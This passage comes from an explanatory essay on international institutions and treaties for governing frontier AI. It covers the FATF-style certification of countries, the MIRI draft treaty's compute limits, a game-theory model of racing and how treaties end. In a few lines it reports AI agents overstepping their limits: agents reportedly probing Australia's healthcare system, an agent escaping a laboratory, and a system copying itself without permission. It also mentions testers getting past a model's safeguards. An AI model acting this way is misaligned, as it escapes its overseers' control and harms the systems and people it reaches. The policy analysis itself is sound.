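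| Joint research | European Organization for Nuclear Research (CERN), 1954 | Runs particle accelerators | No member could afford the machines alone |
| Distribution of benefits | Gavi, the Vaccine Alliance, 2000 | Pays for vaccines in poor countries | Donors' money and large joint orders |

The IPCC has influenced governments but cannot compel them to act. Its first report, in 1990, helped bring about the UN climate convention of 1992, and governments find its summaries hard to disown because their own delegates approve every line. But global emissions have kept rising, and a full assessment takes five to seven years. If an AI panel took that long, any frontier model it studied would be obsolete by the time it reported.

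CERN's twelve founding states agreed that it would do no military work and would publish its results. Those conditions suited particle physics, but governments and companies have military and commercial reasons to keep advanced AI to themselves.

Emergency coordination requires the least from governments. In 1986 the Soviet Union acknowledged the Chernobyl accident only after instruments in Sweden had detected the radiation, and five months later states adopted a convention requiring early notification of nuclear accidents. OpenAI's agents reportedly probed Australia's national healthcare system, and a similar duty to report AI incidents would have helped Australia.

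Sharing the benefits of AI can also spread its dangers. In the 1950s Canada gave India a research reactor for peaceful purposes, and India used plutonium from the reactor in its first nuclear test in 1974. An institution that gave poor countries the weights of frontier models would run a similar risk. It could reduce that risk by running the models on its own servers and paying for those countries to use them.

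### Four institutions for advanced AI

Lewis Ho, Joslyn Barnhart and colleagues grouped these tasks into four possible institutions in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023):

1. A Commission on Frontier AI would bring experts to an agreed view of the technology's risks and opportunities. It would have little settled science to work with, and governments might politicise it.
2. An Advanced AI Governance Organisation would set standards, help countries apply them and perhaps monitor compliance. It would have to revise its standards quickly and persuade the leading states to join.
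3. A Frontier AI Collaborative would develop or buy advanced AI for countries that lack it. It could spread dangerous abilities along with useful ones.
4. An AI Safety Project would give leading researchers plenty of computing power and access to companies' models. It might draw safety researchers away from the companies, which might also refuse to share their models.

The first is the easiest to set up, and the UN's new scientific panel already does much of what it would do. The governance organisation matters most for existential risk, because it is the only one of the four designed to constrain developers. Most of the disagreement is about how it would secure compliance.

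### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and Reuel, 2023) proposed an organisation that would certify countries instead of companies or models. A certified country would refuse to import goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and it could stop exporting specialised chips to them. The organisation could make both trade rules a condition of certification, so a country that broke them would lose its certificate.

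Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, developed the idea in *Foreign Affairs* on 3 December 2026. Trager (2026) sees little hope that the United States and China will soon sign a binding treaty on the pace of AI development. He proposes a standards body that governments could build within months:

1. The founding governments create the body through a declaration at a summit or a ministers' meeting, without a treaty.
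2. The members agree on safety standards. These might prohibit models that pose serious biological risks or threaten critical infrastructure, require outside evaluations, and allow recursive self-improvement only under strict supervision and if people can stop it.
3. Each member writes the standards into its own law and enforces them against its own companies.
4. The body compares each country's rules with the standards, certifies those that meet them and names those that do not. It also collects data from the companies that supply computing power.
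5. Members stop trading AI technology with countries that fail, which covers imported AI services as well as exported chips, cloud computing and models.

Like ICAO and the FATF, the institution would judge how well governments regulate and leave other states and the market to apply pressure. It would not send foreign inspectors into companies.

The FATF is Trager's main example. A short paragraph in a G7 summit declaration created it in 1989. It has grown from 16 to 40 members, and about 200 jurisdictions have promised to apply its standards. Countries that fall short go on a grey list or, in the worst cases, a black list, and many banks then avoid them for fear of large fines. Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold of the International Monetary Fund estimated in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021) that grey-listing reduces a country's capital inflows by 7.6% of GDP on average. The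 FATF can also act fast. It adopted rules on terrorist financing within weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001.

Reading laws is easier than inspecting laboratories. Trager points out that nobody would have to visit California to learn whether the United States makes companies report AI incidents. But the reporting duties are in state laws, so the certifiers would have to check which incidents each law covers and decide whether these laws amount to a national rule, given that Congress might preempt all of them a year later.

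Good laws may also go unenforced. The FATF's own 2022 review found that 76% of countries had satisfactorily adopted its recommendations, but that many were not applying them effectively. If certifiers checked documents alone, they would approve an AI regulator with excellent statutes but only ten employees. They would therefore need to examine how regulators handle actual cases, which takes longer and requires confidential information.

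A more serious weakness is that the FATF has been tougher on small countries than on powerful ones. In 2016 it rated the United States non-compliant with its standard on identifying companies' real owners, yet it never put the country on the grey list. Frontier AI is concentrated in the United States and China, the two countries that others would find hardest to punish. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) puts the American share of global AI computing capacity at roughly 75%, China's at 15% and the EU's at about 5%. A country that cut off American AI would deprive its own banks and hospitals of services they use every day.

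Trager expects the United States and China to join if their trading partners do, and those partners have some leverage through the chip supply chain. The Netherlands makes the most advanced lithography machines, Germany supplies optical equipment, South Korea makes memory, and Japan and Taiwan supply chipmaking materials. Together they could severely disrupt the production of advanced chips. But Taiwan relies on the United States for weapons, and Japan and South Korea host American troops, so an embargo against the United States is hard to imagine.

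The threat is more believable against a smaller country that tries to attract developers with lax rules. Certification would be useful even if it never restrained a superpower, because governments often hesitate to regulate for fear that companies will move abroad. A developer that moved to an uncertified country would lose its chips and many of its customers.

### A single joint laboratory

*International Governance of Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) compares three arrangements. A non-proliferation regime would keep the most advanced AI in a few countries. Under a verification regime, rivals would keep developing AI and check that the others respected agreed limits. Under an international monopoly, a single organisation would develop the most advanced systems on behalf of all its members.

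Giving a joint laboratory a monopoly on training large models would require less intrusive monitoring. Inspectors would mainly need to know whether anyone else was training them, whereas in a verification regime they might have to find out what a company had trained and whether it had taken the right precautions. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that a monopoly might require states to give up some of their sovereignty, and they conclude that it is too soon to say which of the three is most feasible.

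Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis described a strict version in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023). Their consortium would be the only institution allowed to develop advanced AI, and a global moratorium would prohibit anyone else from doing so.

A monopoly would end the race among companies, but it would also concentrate the danger in one laboratory. No competitor could expose its mistakes, spies would know where to look, and whoever controlled it would control the world's most powerful AI.

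Cost is another obstacle. Prothom Alo's *এআই ‘শাসনব্যবস্থায়’ ভূরাজনীতির টানাপোড়েন* cites Stanford figures showing that private investors put $286 billion into AI in the United States in 2025 and $12 billion in China. CERN spends less than $2 billion a year. Governments could afford a joint laboratory of CERN's size for safety research, but a monopoly on frontier development would require them to take over or close much of what those investors paid for. The American government would have to agree to this while the United States was ahead in AI.

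### The nuclear comparison

Politicians who want an international AI agency usually mention the IAEA. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Most of those that discuss an "IAEA for AI" also stress that the comparison fits badly.

The most ambitious precedent, the Baruch Plan, failed. The United States presented it to the United Nations in 1946. An international authority would have owned or controlled every dangerous stage of nuclear work, from uranium mines to reactors. The United States would have given up its bombs, but only once the controls were working, and the Soviet Union would have had no veto over punishments. The Soviets rejected the plan and tested their own bomb in 1949. Boudreaux and colleagues, one of the groups Hatz reviews, conclude that the Soviets saw it as an attempt to preserve American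 dominance. A proposal to freeze AI development while American companies lead would probably look much the same to China.

The IAEA itself does a more limited job. Its inspectors check that countries without nuclear weapons do not secretly make them. The agency counts 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, as roughly enough for one bomb. Producing that much takes reactors or enrichment plants, and inspectors can measure what goes in and what comes out.

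AI has no equally convenient material. The weights of a frontier model fit on a portable drive, and a thief can copy them without removing the original. Specialised chips are the closest equivalent, because few companies can make them. But Hatz notes, citing Sastry and colleagues, that chips are harder to detect than radioactive material, and that hardware controls do little once somebody has released the weights.

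Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, are more optimistic. They argue that governments can constrain how developers build and deploy frontier AI in ways that outsiders can verify and independently audit. An inspector would then look at a developer's procedures as well as its hardware, much as METR now does at Anthropic.

Ownership is different too. Governments built the first nuclear weapons and could order their own laboratories to stop, whereas private companies build frontier models.

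AI is also developing much faster. President Dwight Eisenhower proposed the IAEA in December 1953, and it came into being in July 1957. At Epoch AI's median growth rate, the largest training run would grow more than 200-fold in that time. Hiroshima also left little doubt about what a nuclear weapon could do, but governments still disagree about whether AI could cause a catastrophe.

The IAEA is an especially poor guide to restraining the countries that lead in AI. The five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers accept inspections only voluntarily, at civilian sites they offer. Lee, in *Why the U.S. and China can't hit the brakes on AI*, draws hope from the agency's founding in 1957, which he attributes to the superpowers realising that nuclear weapons could destroy them both. The superpowers did come to share an interest in stopping other countries from getting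 the bomb. But their own arsenals grew for decades after the agency was founded, and they limited those arsenals through treaties with each other, not through the IAEA. An AI agency modelled on the IAEA might keep dangerous systems from spreading to new countries while the United States and China continued to develop them.

Even in weaker states, inspections have had mixed results. Iraq hid a weapons programme from the agency until its defeat in 1991, and North Korea expelled the inspectors before testing a bomb in 2006. After the Iraqi case, the agency asked states for wider access, including to undeclared sites. That experience is useful to anyone designing AI inspections, and it supports Hatz's conclusion that the comparison is worth making even where nobody should copy the institution. She values the comparison because it provides warnings and concepts, and makes people feel free to consider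 ambitious ideas.

### What already exists

The United Nations created two AI bodies in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity and assess evidence without recommending particular policies. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting open to all member states. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, and that the panel released its preliminary report there.

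| Institution | Task | Output so far | Whom it can bind |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | Assess the evidence on AI's risks and benefits | Preliminary report in July 2026, first thematic brief in September | Nobody |
| UN Global Dialogue | Let all countries discuss AI policy | First meeting in July 2026 | Nobody |
| International AI Safety Report | Summarise research on the risks of general-purpose AI | Full editions in January 2025 and February 2026 | Nobody |
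| Network of AI safety institutes | Develop shared testing methods | Joint testing exercises | Nobody |
| Council of Europe convention on AI | Protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law | A treaty, open for signature since September 2024 | States that ratify it, once it is in force |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Promote cooperation and help developing countries use AI | China announced its formation in July 2026 | Its announced aims include no binding rules |

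Yoshua Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, which began as a project of the 2023 summit in Britain. He also co-chairs the UN panel, which covers some of the same subjects. The panel can claim to speak for more countries, but the report began more than a year earlier.

Neither body can make a developer disclose its research. According to El Balad's *في أروقة الأمم المتحدة.. إطلاق دعوة دولية للرقابة على نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي*, UN Secretary-General António Guterres has invited experts from frontier laboratories and safety institutes to contribute to the panel's work. An assessment of models that companies use only internally will therefore depend on what those companies choose to share.

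The network of safety institutes started work in 2024 with ten members, including Britain, the United States, the EU, Japan and Kenya, but not China. Under President Trump, according to Prothom Alo, the American institute has turned from safety towards national security and strategic competition. The Atlantic Council's *Want AI you can trust?* still argues for building on such institutes as a network without a central authority. The institutes can compare test results and methods quickly because they employ people who run the tests. But a network can do little when one member's government decides not to share, as the British institute's loss of access showed.

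The Council of Europe's convention is the only legally binding one of the six, but it hardly addresses existential risk. It needs five ratifications to take effect, including three from Council members. It applies mainly to public authorities and companies acting for them, and lets each state decide how to deal with other companies. It exempts national security and generally doesn't cover research and development on systems not yet in use, unless testing might interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A frontier model that escaped from an internal test could easily fall outside the convention.

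China's World AI Cooperation Organization started with 38 countries. A former OECD official who oversaw the drafting of UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics writes in Prothom Alo that all of them are partners in China's Belt and Road infrastructure programme. The organisation is to promote cooperation, finance infrastructure and transfer technology. The official sees it as part of a Chinese effort to lead in writing the world's AI rules, and doubts that it will meet the need for better governance.

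The new organisation offers developing countries a say in the rules, which Western proposals often leave until last. Many of these countries took no part in drafting the OECD's AI principles, which countries must accept to join its 46-member partnership on AI. Chinese developers also publish capable models that poor countries can download. A Western standards body that offered only restrictions would struggle to compete for members.

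In theory the UN Security Council can already bind every state. It could declare an AI system a threat to international peace and require states to act, as it has done with terrorist financing. But the United States and China can each veto such a resolution.

### The leaders' call of September 2026

On 21 September 2026, as world leaders gathered for the UN General Assembly, Finland's president Alexander Stubb and Norway's prime minister Jonas Gahr Støre launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Its 22 signatories are leaders and foreign ministers of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission.

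The signatories ask companies for transparent safety protocols, including "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and evaluators with enough access to assess the risks. They ask governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure every region has access to trusted evaluation. They also ask UN members to build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that would set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. Støre compared the institution to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026).

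The world leaders' call lacks details a negotiator would need. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that it sets no thresholds and creates no agency or testing regime. The call also asks companies for mandatory testing, although only a government can make testing mandatory.

Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Africa, Kenya, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates were among the first to sign. The United States, China, Britain and France were not, and neither was India, as The Indian Express' *AI global governance needs China to sign on* notes. The United States and China together hold about 90% of AI computing capacity, according to the Korea Times, so all the signatories combined have at most about 10%. The signatories include two of the five suppliers on Trager's list, the Netherlands and Germany, but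 not the other three, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan.

Guterres welcomed the call the same day. According to Aguirre (2026) in *Statement*, a Future of Life Institute response, the UN's scientific panel warned that day that current safeguards were "unravelling". On 22 September President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. The next day Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, asked the Security Council for international cooperation and common testing standards. At the same meeting, Trump's science adviser Michael Kratsios rejected centralised international control.

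Some American opponents see such a body as a threat to sovereignty. *A Faction of AI Leaders Want to Outsource American Sovereignty*, published in the opinion newsletter The Dossier, argues that China would not keep its word and that employees of AI companies would end up on any committee that set the pace of AI development. The second objection resembles the worry about regulatory capture. It applies most to a body with discretion over individual models, and less to Trager's proposal, in which governments agree on published standards and each enforces its own law.

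Other critics thought the call was too slow. In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, Matthias Spielkamp of the Berlin group AlgorithmWatch says that a global agreement would take years, while the EU and the United States could already enforce existing laws, including those against hacking. Aguirre wants every country to immediately start licensing the development and release of AI, and to shut out companies that fail basic safety requirements. Both are right that governments don't need to wait for a treaty. But Finland's licensing rules cannot stop a training run in Texas, and certifiers would have little to certify without national laws, so national and international oversight support each other.

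The signatories could act together without the superpowers. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a proposal by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr that countries such as India, Japan, Brazil and the EU members require testing and independent audits for access to their combined markets. This is more practical than an embargo on chips because it applies to companies instead of whole countries, and a developer might accept an audit to keep several hundred million customers. It would not cover models that developers keep for internal use.

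More than 30 leaders had endorsed the call by the end of October, but it competes with many other proposals. *Look to the Skies*, an article in the UN Foundation's newsletter, lists several from the General Assembly, including a UN convention from Türkiye, a framework convention from Singapore, global principles from Britain and a risk-assessment framework from Guterres. LaForge and Orr suggest that middle powers prepare a common agenda for the AI summit in Geneva in June 2027.

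### One central body or several

A single organisation could apply one set of definitions and thresholds. Developers would report each incident only once, and a country with lax rules could not seek out a more lenient forum. It would also be clear who was responsible. IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge*, whose author was the OECD's chief of staff and G20 sherpa, argues that when the Security Council discussed AI, many members worried about intruding on other UN agencies, so nobody took charge.

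A universal body would also have more legitimacy. Mail & Guardian's *The case for United Nations leadership on AI* (2026) argues that African and other developing countries have every reason to insist on a strong UN role, since few of them build frontier models but they may suffer disproportionately from fraud, cyberattacks and lost jobs. Their priorities may differ from those of people who worry about extinction. *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN*, Goldberg's interview with Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation, describes rich and poor countries as seeing the risks very differently. A central UN body might therefore spend much of its time on matters other than loss of control.

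The UN is also slow when its members disagree. It has discussed autonomous weapons since 2013 without producing a treaty. The Indian Express describes a similar history for cybersecurity, where a group of government experts first met in 2004 and took until 2015 to agree on 11 voluntary norms. The group then deadlocked, and from 2018 members worked on two rival tracks, one sponsored by Russia and the other backed by the United States.

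Smaller groups have moved faster. The International Energy Agency began work about a year after the oil embargo of 1973, and the FATF issued its first recommendations within a year of its founding. Both started with a limited task and a few countries that already wanted it done. Carnegie Endowment (2024) concluded that AI's problems are too varied and geopolitics too complicated for one global body to handle, and expected several overlapping institutions instead.

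The tasks also require different members. A scientific panel is more credible if it includes every region. Inspections of large data centres involve only the few countries that have them, but fail if either of the two largest refuses. An emergency service needs staff on duty at night and a contact in each government, and it cannot wait for a vote. If one organisation did all of this, a dispute over inspections could delay the exchange of warnings.

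Several bodies would therefore probably achieve more than one new agency, and sooner. The Indian Express proposes such a division, with binding national law, shared capability thresholds, cross-border incident reports, a scientific panel, and IAEA-style verification for only the most capable systems. The main danger is that the bodies adopt incompatible standards. If the Western network of institutes and China's organisation defined a serious incident differently, an agent that escaped from a laboratory in Shanghai might never appear in a warning to Nairobi or Berlin. Even if states could agree on nothing else, they could easily prevent this by agreeing on one incident form and one list of contacts.

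## What states would agree to, and why they would keep to it

A common form for reporting AI incidents would require almost nothing of governments. A treaty against superintelligence would require the United States and China to inspect each other's data centres and give up the technology in which each most wants to lead. Several possible terms fall between these extremes. The more a term requires of a government, the more reason that government needs to believe that the others will keep to it.

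### Terms from notification to a halt

| Term | What a state gives up | What the term leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Incident notification | Some secrecy about failures | The incidents themselves |
| Shared testing standards | The freedom to use easier tests | Release of models that fail, unless national law forbids it |
| Red lines, meaning specific prohibited uses or behaviours | Particular military or commercial options | Progress towards more capable models |
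| Limits on training | Larger models | Better models from better methods |
| A halt to work on superintelligence | The chance to get there first | Misuse of existing models |

Reporting an escaped agent does not require a state to slow its own developers, and the state gets warnings from others in return. But a government can report only what its developers notice, and OpenAI was slow to recognise what its agents were doing in 2026. Governments will also be tempted to keep quiet about a failure in a secret military project.

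Shared testing standards would let a regulator in one country rely on results from another. Stricter terms also depend on them. For example, a ban on models that can help make a pathogen needs an agreed test for that ability. Some tests would be hard to share, because a good set of questions about making a pathogen would be useful to someone trying to make one.

More than 200 prominent people and 70 organisations backed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched during the UN General Assembly in September 2025. It asked governments to agree on prohibitions by the end of 2026, with robust enforcement, and gave examples instead of treaty text. Some are uses, such as letting AI control nuclear weapons, and others are behaviours, such as a system copying itself without permission. A government can rule out a use by giving orders to its own armed forces, but to rule out a behaviour it must make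 private companies prevent something they may neither intend nor notice. Governments had not concluded such an agreement by early December 2026.

States have banned technologies early in the past. A 1995 protocol prohibits the use and transfer of laser weapons designed to blind people permanently. It does not prohibit developing or testing them, which is tolerable because they do harm only when fired. Loss of control of an AI system can begin during development, so a ban on use alone could come too late.

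A limit on training applies earlier and, because it is a number, leaves less to argue about. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cap underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. They had left underground tests out of their 1963 ban because such tests were difficult to detect. States will probably likewise limit AI training only where they think they could detect violations.

The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 goes furthest, calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. Tens of thousands of people signed it. It does not define consensus or describe inspections, so governments that agreed with it would still have to work out both in a treaty.

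### The MIRI draft treaty

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that most other countries would join. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that has warned about superintelligence for two decades, published the draft in November 2025.

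In Article I, each state promises not to develop superintelligence, to prevent its development at home, and not to obstruct reasonable measures against it elsewhere. Article II defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can safely test whether an AI meets that definition, so the draft presumes that any unauthorised training above its limits is an attempt to build superintelligence. Article III gives the United States and China each a veto over the body that would run the agreement.

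Article IV sets the limits on training.

| Training compute | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited, apart from approved exceptions |
| Above 10²³ FLOP of further training on an existing model | Prohibited |

The upper threshold is a tenth of that in the EU's AI Act and a hundredth of that in the American laws. Those laws only impose duties on developers above their thresholds, whereas this proposal would have made DeepSeek's V3 illegal. Scher and colleagues chose a low figure because nobody knows how much compute produces a dangerous model, and because later methods will get more out of the same amount of compute.

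A medical research group that wanted to train a model with 5 × 10²² FLOP would have to hand over its code, training data and an estimate of the compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, and the group could use only methods on an approved list. The coalition's technical body could pause the run if the model showed worrying abilities. It could also make exceptions for medicine or self-driving cars, even above 10²⁴ FLOP.

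By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and people could continue to use them under the treaty. The limit on further training would prevent large improvements to these models, but stripping a model's safeguards takes far less compute than any of the treaty's thresholds. The treaty would therefore do little to stop criminals from misusing models that anyone can already download.

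Article V would give states 120 days to bring every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into declared facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists. That many chips would take about a week to perform 10²² FLOP and about two years to perform 10²⁴. Owners would keep their chips, and large data centres could stay where they are, but a company with a small cluster might have to move it and use it remotely.

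Under Article VI, the coalition would track new chips from the factory onwards, and normally only members could buy them. The United States and China could also cap annual production, so that no country could stockpile chips and then leave the coalition. Article VII would let inspectors check what the chips are doing, and chips whose use they could not verify would have to stay switched off.

Article VIII restricts research, which Scher and colleagues admit is normally a bad idea. They cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a run at the lower threshold would match today's run at the upper one after

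log 100 / log 3 ≈ 4.2 years.

The treaty would then permit without any approval what it now prohibits. The draft therefore restricts research on better training methods for general-purpose models, training across many small sites, better ways of making AI chips, and more efficient chip designs. States would have to stop people from funding, publishing or teaching whatever the coalition prohibits. Article IX requires each state to create an agency that can punish violations, and allows inspectors to interview researchers. The authors think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills.

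American law has a precedent for banning papers about AI training methods. Since 1946 it has treated certain information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment somebody creates it, even outside government. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never decided whether the rule violates free speech. A ban on training papers would almost certainly reach the court.

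The later articles provide for short-notice inspections, a procedure for resolving disputes, and "protective actions" against a state or group that builds superintelligence anyway. These actions would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could escalate to disrupting the project. The restrictions would last until researchers had a record of solving alignment problems over several years and agreed that their methods worked, which could take decades.

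Scher and colleagues accept that governments will not sign this agreement now, so they propose building up to it in stages, beginning with transparency and confidence-building measures. Chip consolidation could also be gradual. In one version, states declare clusters of more than 100,000 H100s within ten days and those of more than 10,000 within the next 30. A slower start makes inspection easier, but it gives a dishonest government more time to hide the smaller clusters.

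### Objections to the draft

The authors themselves list many drawbacks, including that the United States would give up its lead. The most immediate drawback is that inspections would be intrusive. Chinese inspectors could read the training data of an American medical project and refuse permission for it. The draft allows more automated checks at sensitive sites, such as those of intelligence agencies, but every such concession gives the other side a reason to suspect that forbidden work is happening there.

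The lost benefits are harder to estimate. People could still use today's models, and research on drugs or materials could continue. But the draft restricts research on more efficient chips, so even permitted uses of AI would get cheaper more slowly, possibly for decades. Scher and colleagues argue that a 10% chance of extinction would be unacceptable in any other field. Someone who accepts the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% could reasonably reject the agreement.

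They also argue that early AI systems might not solve the alignment problem quickly, so governments should prepare for a long halt even if a short one turns out to be enough. This is a sensible way to draft a treaty, because ending one early is easier than extending one that companies expect to expire.

The draft would concentrate power in two governments, each with a veto, and give them lists of chips and researchers. The case for it is that the present course is worse, because between one and ten people might end up controlling an aligned superintelligence. That argument assumes that superintelligence is coming and that somebody could control it, so a critic who doubts either would see only new powers of surveillance.

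The gravest objection is that enforcement could start a war. Scher and colleagues treat a single superintelligence outside the treaty as comparable to a large nuclear exchange. Governments that believed this might consider attacking a data centre in a nuclear-armed country, and they might be wrong about what the data centre was doing. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons programmes that turned out not to exist, and the draft treaty's presumption of guilt would make such mistakes easier. Consolidation helps somewhat, because outsiders can often switch off a known facility without hurting anyone, but only if its owner lets them in.

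### A game between two states

Whether two states would keep to any of these limits depends partly on how dangerous they think racing is. Suppose each can hold back or race. If both hold back, each gains 50 points. If only one races, it gains 80 and the other gains 10. If both race, each gains 40. In a catastrophe, each state would lose 500 points, no matter who caused it.

In the low-danger case, both states put the chance of a catastrophe at 2% if one of them races and 4% if both do. In the high-danger case, they put it at 10% and 12%. A state that races alone therefore expects 70 points (80 − 0.02 × 500) in the low-danger case and 30 points (80 − 0.10 × 500) in the high-danger case.

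| A state's choice and its rival's | Its result, low danger | Its result, high danger |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 50 | 50 |
| It races alone | 70 | 30 |
| It holds back while the rival races | 0 | −40 |
| Both race | 20 | −20 |

When the danger is low, each state does better by racing, whatever its rival does (70 instead of 50 if the rival holds back, 20 instead of 0 if the rival races). So both race and get 20, although both would have got 50 by holding back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a promise alone does not solve it, because each state gains by breaking its promise.

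With high danger, a state that expects its rival to hold back does better by holding back too, since 50 is more than 30. If it expects the rival to race, it should race as well, since −20 is better than −40. Joint restraint is now stable, but so is a race that both states regard as a disaster. If *t* is the probability that the rival will hold back, restraint is the better choice when

50*t* − 40(1 − *t*) > 30*t* − 20(1 − *t*),

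which is true when *t* is above 50%. Inspections could help such states simply by raising *t*, even if nobody ever imposed a penalty.

The boundary between the two kinds of game is a 6% chance of catastrophe from racing alone, because 80 − 0.06 × 500 = 50. The 6% figure depends on the invented points, but regardless of them, evidence of the danger can make an agreement stable only if it convinces both governments. A government that trusts its own engineers may also think that only its rival's racing is dangerous.

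The game assumes that the two states are equals, but American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, according to Finke (2026) in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*. The leader has more to lose from stopping, and the follower may distrust the leader's offer, as the Soviet Union distrusted the Baruch Plan.

### When cheating does not pay

In the low-danger case, an agreement needs penalties. Let *G* be what a state gains by cheating undetected, *F* what it loses if the other side catches it in time, and *d* the probability of being caught. Cheating does not pay if

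*d* × *F* > (1 − *d*) × *G*, or *d* > *G* / (*G* + *F*).

Here *G* is 70 − 50 = 20. If the only punishment is that the agreement collapses and both states race, a state caught cheating falls from 50 points to 20, so *F* is 30 and the chance of detection must exceed 40%. Sanctions that took away another 50 points would lower the requirement to 20%.

Superintelligence could make the gain from cheating much larger. If a state expected a secret project to bring permanent military superiority, and valued that at 500 points more than restraint, the chance of detection would have to exceed 86% to deter it, even with sanctions. Detection would also have to come before the project succeeded, because it might then be impossible to impose the penalty.

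Penalties deter only if other states are willing to impose them despite the harm to themselves, which is doubtful when the violator is the United States or China. Finke assumes that great powers would face few material penalties and would comply mainly to protect their reputations. One proposal would give signatories keys to each other's AI infrastructure, so that any of them could stop a violator's computers. That would make the penalty almost automatic, but it would also let a hostile government shut down a rival's hospitals and banks over an unrelated dispute.

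### How agreements end

States are more willing to sign a treaty they can leave, but if leaving is easy, each state's signature is less useful to the others. Finke compared eight cases, including nuclear, naval and environmental treaties. Most have provisions for a state that wants to leave early, but none names a condition for ending the whole treaty once it has achieved its purpose.

The United States used a withdrawal clause in 2002 to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which had limited missile defences for 30 years. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, and many governments still refuse to recognise that withdrawal. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the size of warships. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave, and the treaty lapsed two years later. The arms race it was meant to prevent soon ended in war. New START, the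 last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in 2026 after Russia had already suspended its participation.

An AI agreement also needs conditions for relaxing it, since most supporters do not want to limit training forever. A fixed end date is easy to check, but it would arrive whether or not AI had become safe. Developers could also spend the last year buying equipment for the day the limit expires. An absence of incidents is weak evidence of safety, because models below the limit might be harmless when larger ones would not be. A government that wanted to keep the limit could also stage an incident.

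Safety tests come closer to the purpose, but companies would work hard to pass them, which would not necessarily make their models safe. Finke describes an experiment in which testers with good incentives spent about 3,000 hours attacking a model's safeguards, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the test to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. If states had accepted the first result, they would have relied on false evidence to lift a treaty's limits.

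Finke recommends limits on training for five years. During that time a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing them, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end. This arrangement gives them time to learn, but a state that wanted to resume development could reject every proposal and refuse the extension. Making continuation the default would remove the incentive to do this, although fewer states might then sign.

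Under the same proposal, a state could leave in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. The clause is mainly meant for a case in which a country outside the agreement suddenly buys enough chips to catch up. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken roughly four months, so members could respond before the outsider overtook them. The notice period is short compared with other treaties, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in one study. It also helps a state that plans to break out, because the state can make every preparation the treaty allows and give notice at the last moment. MIRI's cap on chip production is meant to prevent this.

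### What past treaties have achieved

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, is the most encouraging precedent. Parties had to stop importing the main controlled chemicals from non-members from 1990 and stop exporting to them from 1993. A country that stayed out therefore lost customers and suppliers, and lost more each time another country joined. Developing countries also got extra time to comply and, from 1991, money from a fund. Every UN member eventually ratified the protocol, and production of the chemicals it controls has fallen by about 99%.

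MIRI's rules on chip sales have the same structure, since only countries that join get access to chips. But the ozone negotiators had advantages that AI negotiators lack. Scientists had measured the hole in the ozone layer, a few companies made most of the chemicals, and substitutes were on the way. No substitute for a frontier model offers the same economic and military benefits without the risk. The United States, a leading producer of the chemicals, also wanted the ban, so nobody had to force the most powerful country to join.

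*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, a 2022 PNAS paper by Steven Hoffman, Prativa Baral and colleagues, reviewed 224 studies of treaties' effects and combined the results of the 82 higher-quality ones. Only treaties on trade and finance consistently did what they were meant to do, while those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian law, shipping and security mostly did not. Enforcement mechanisms were the only design choice that seemed able to make these weaker treaties more effective.

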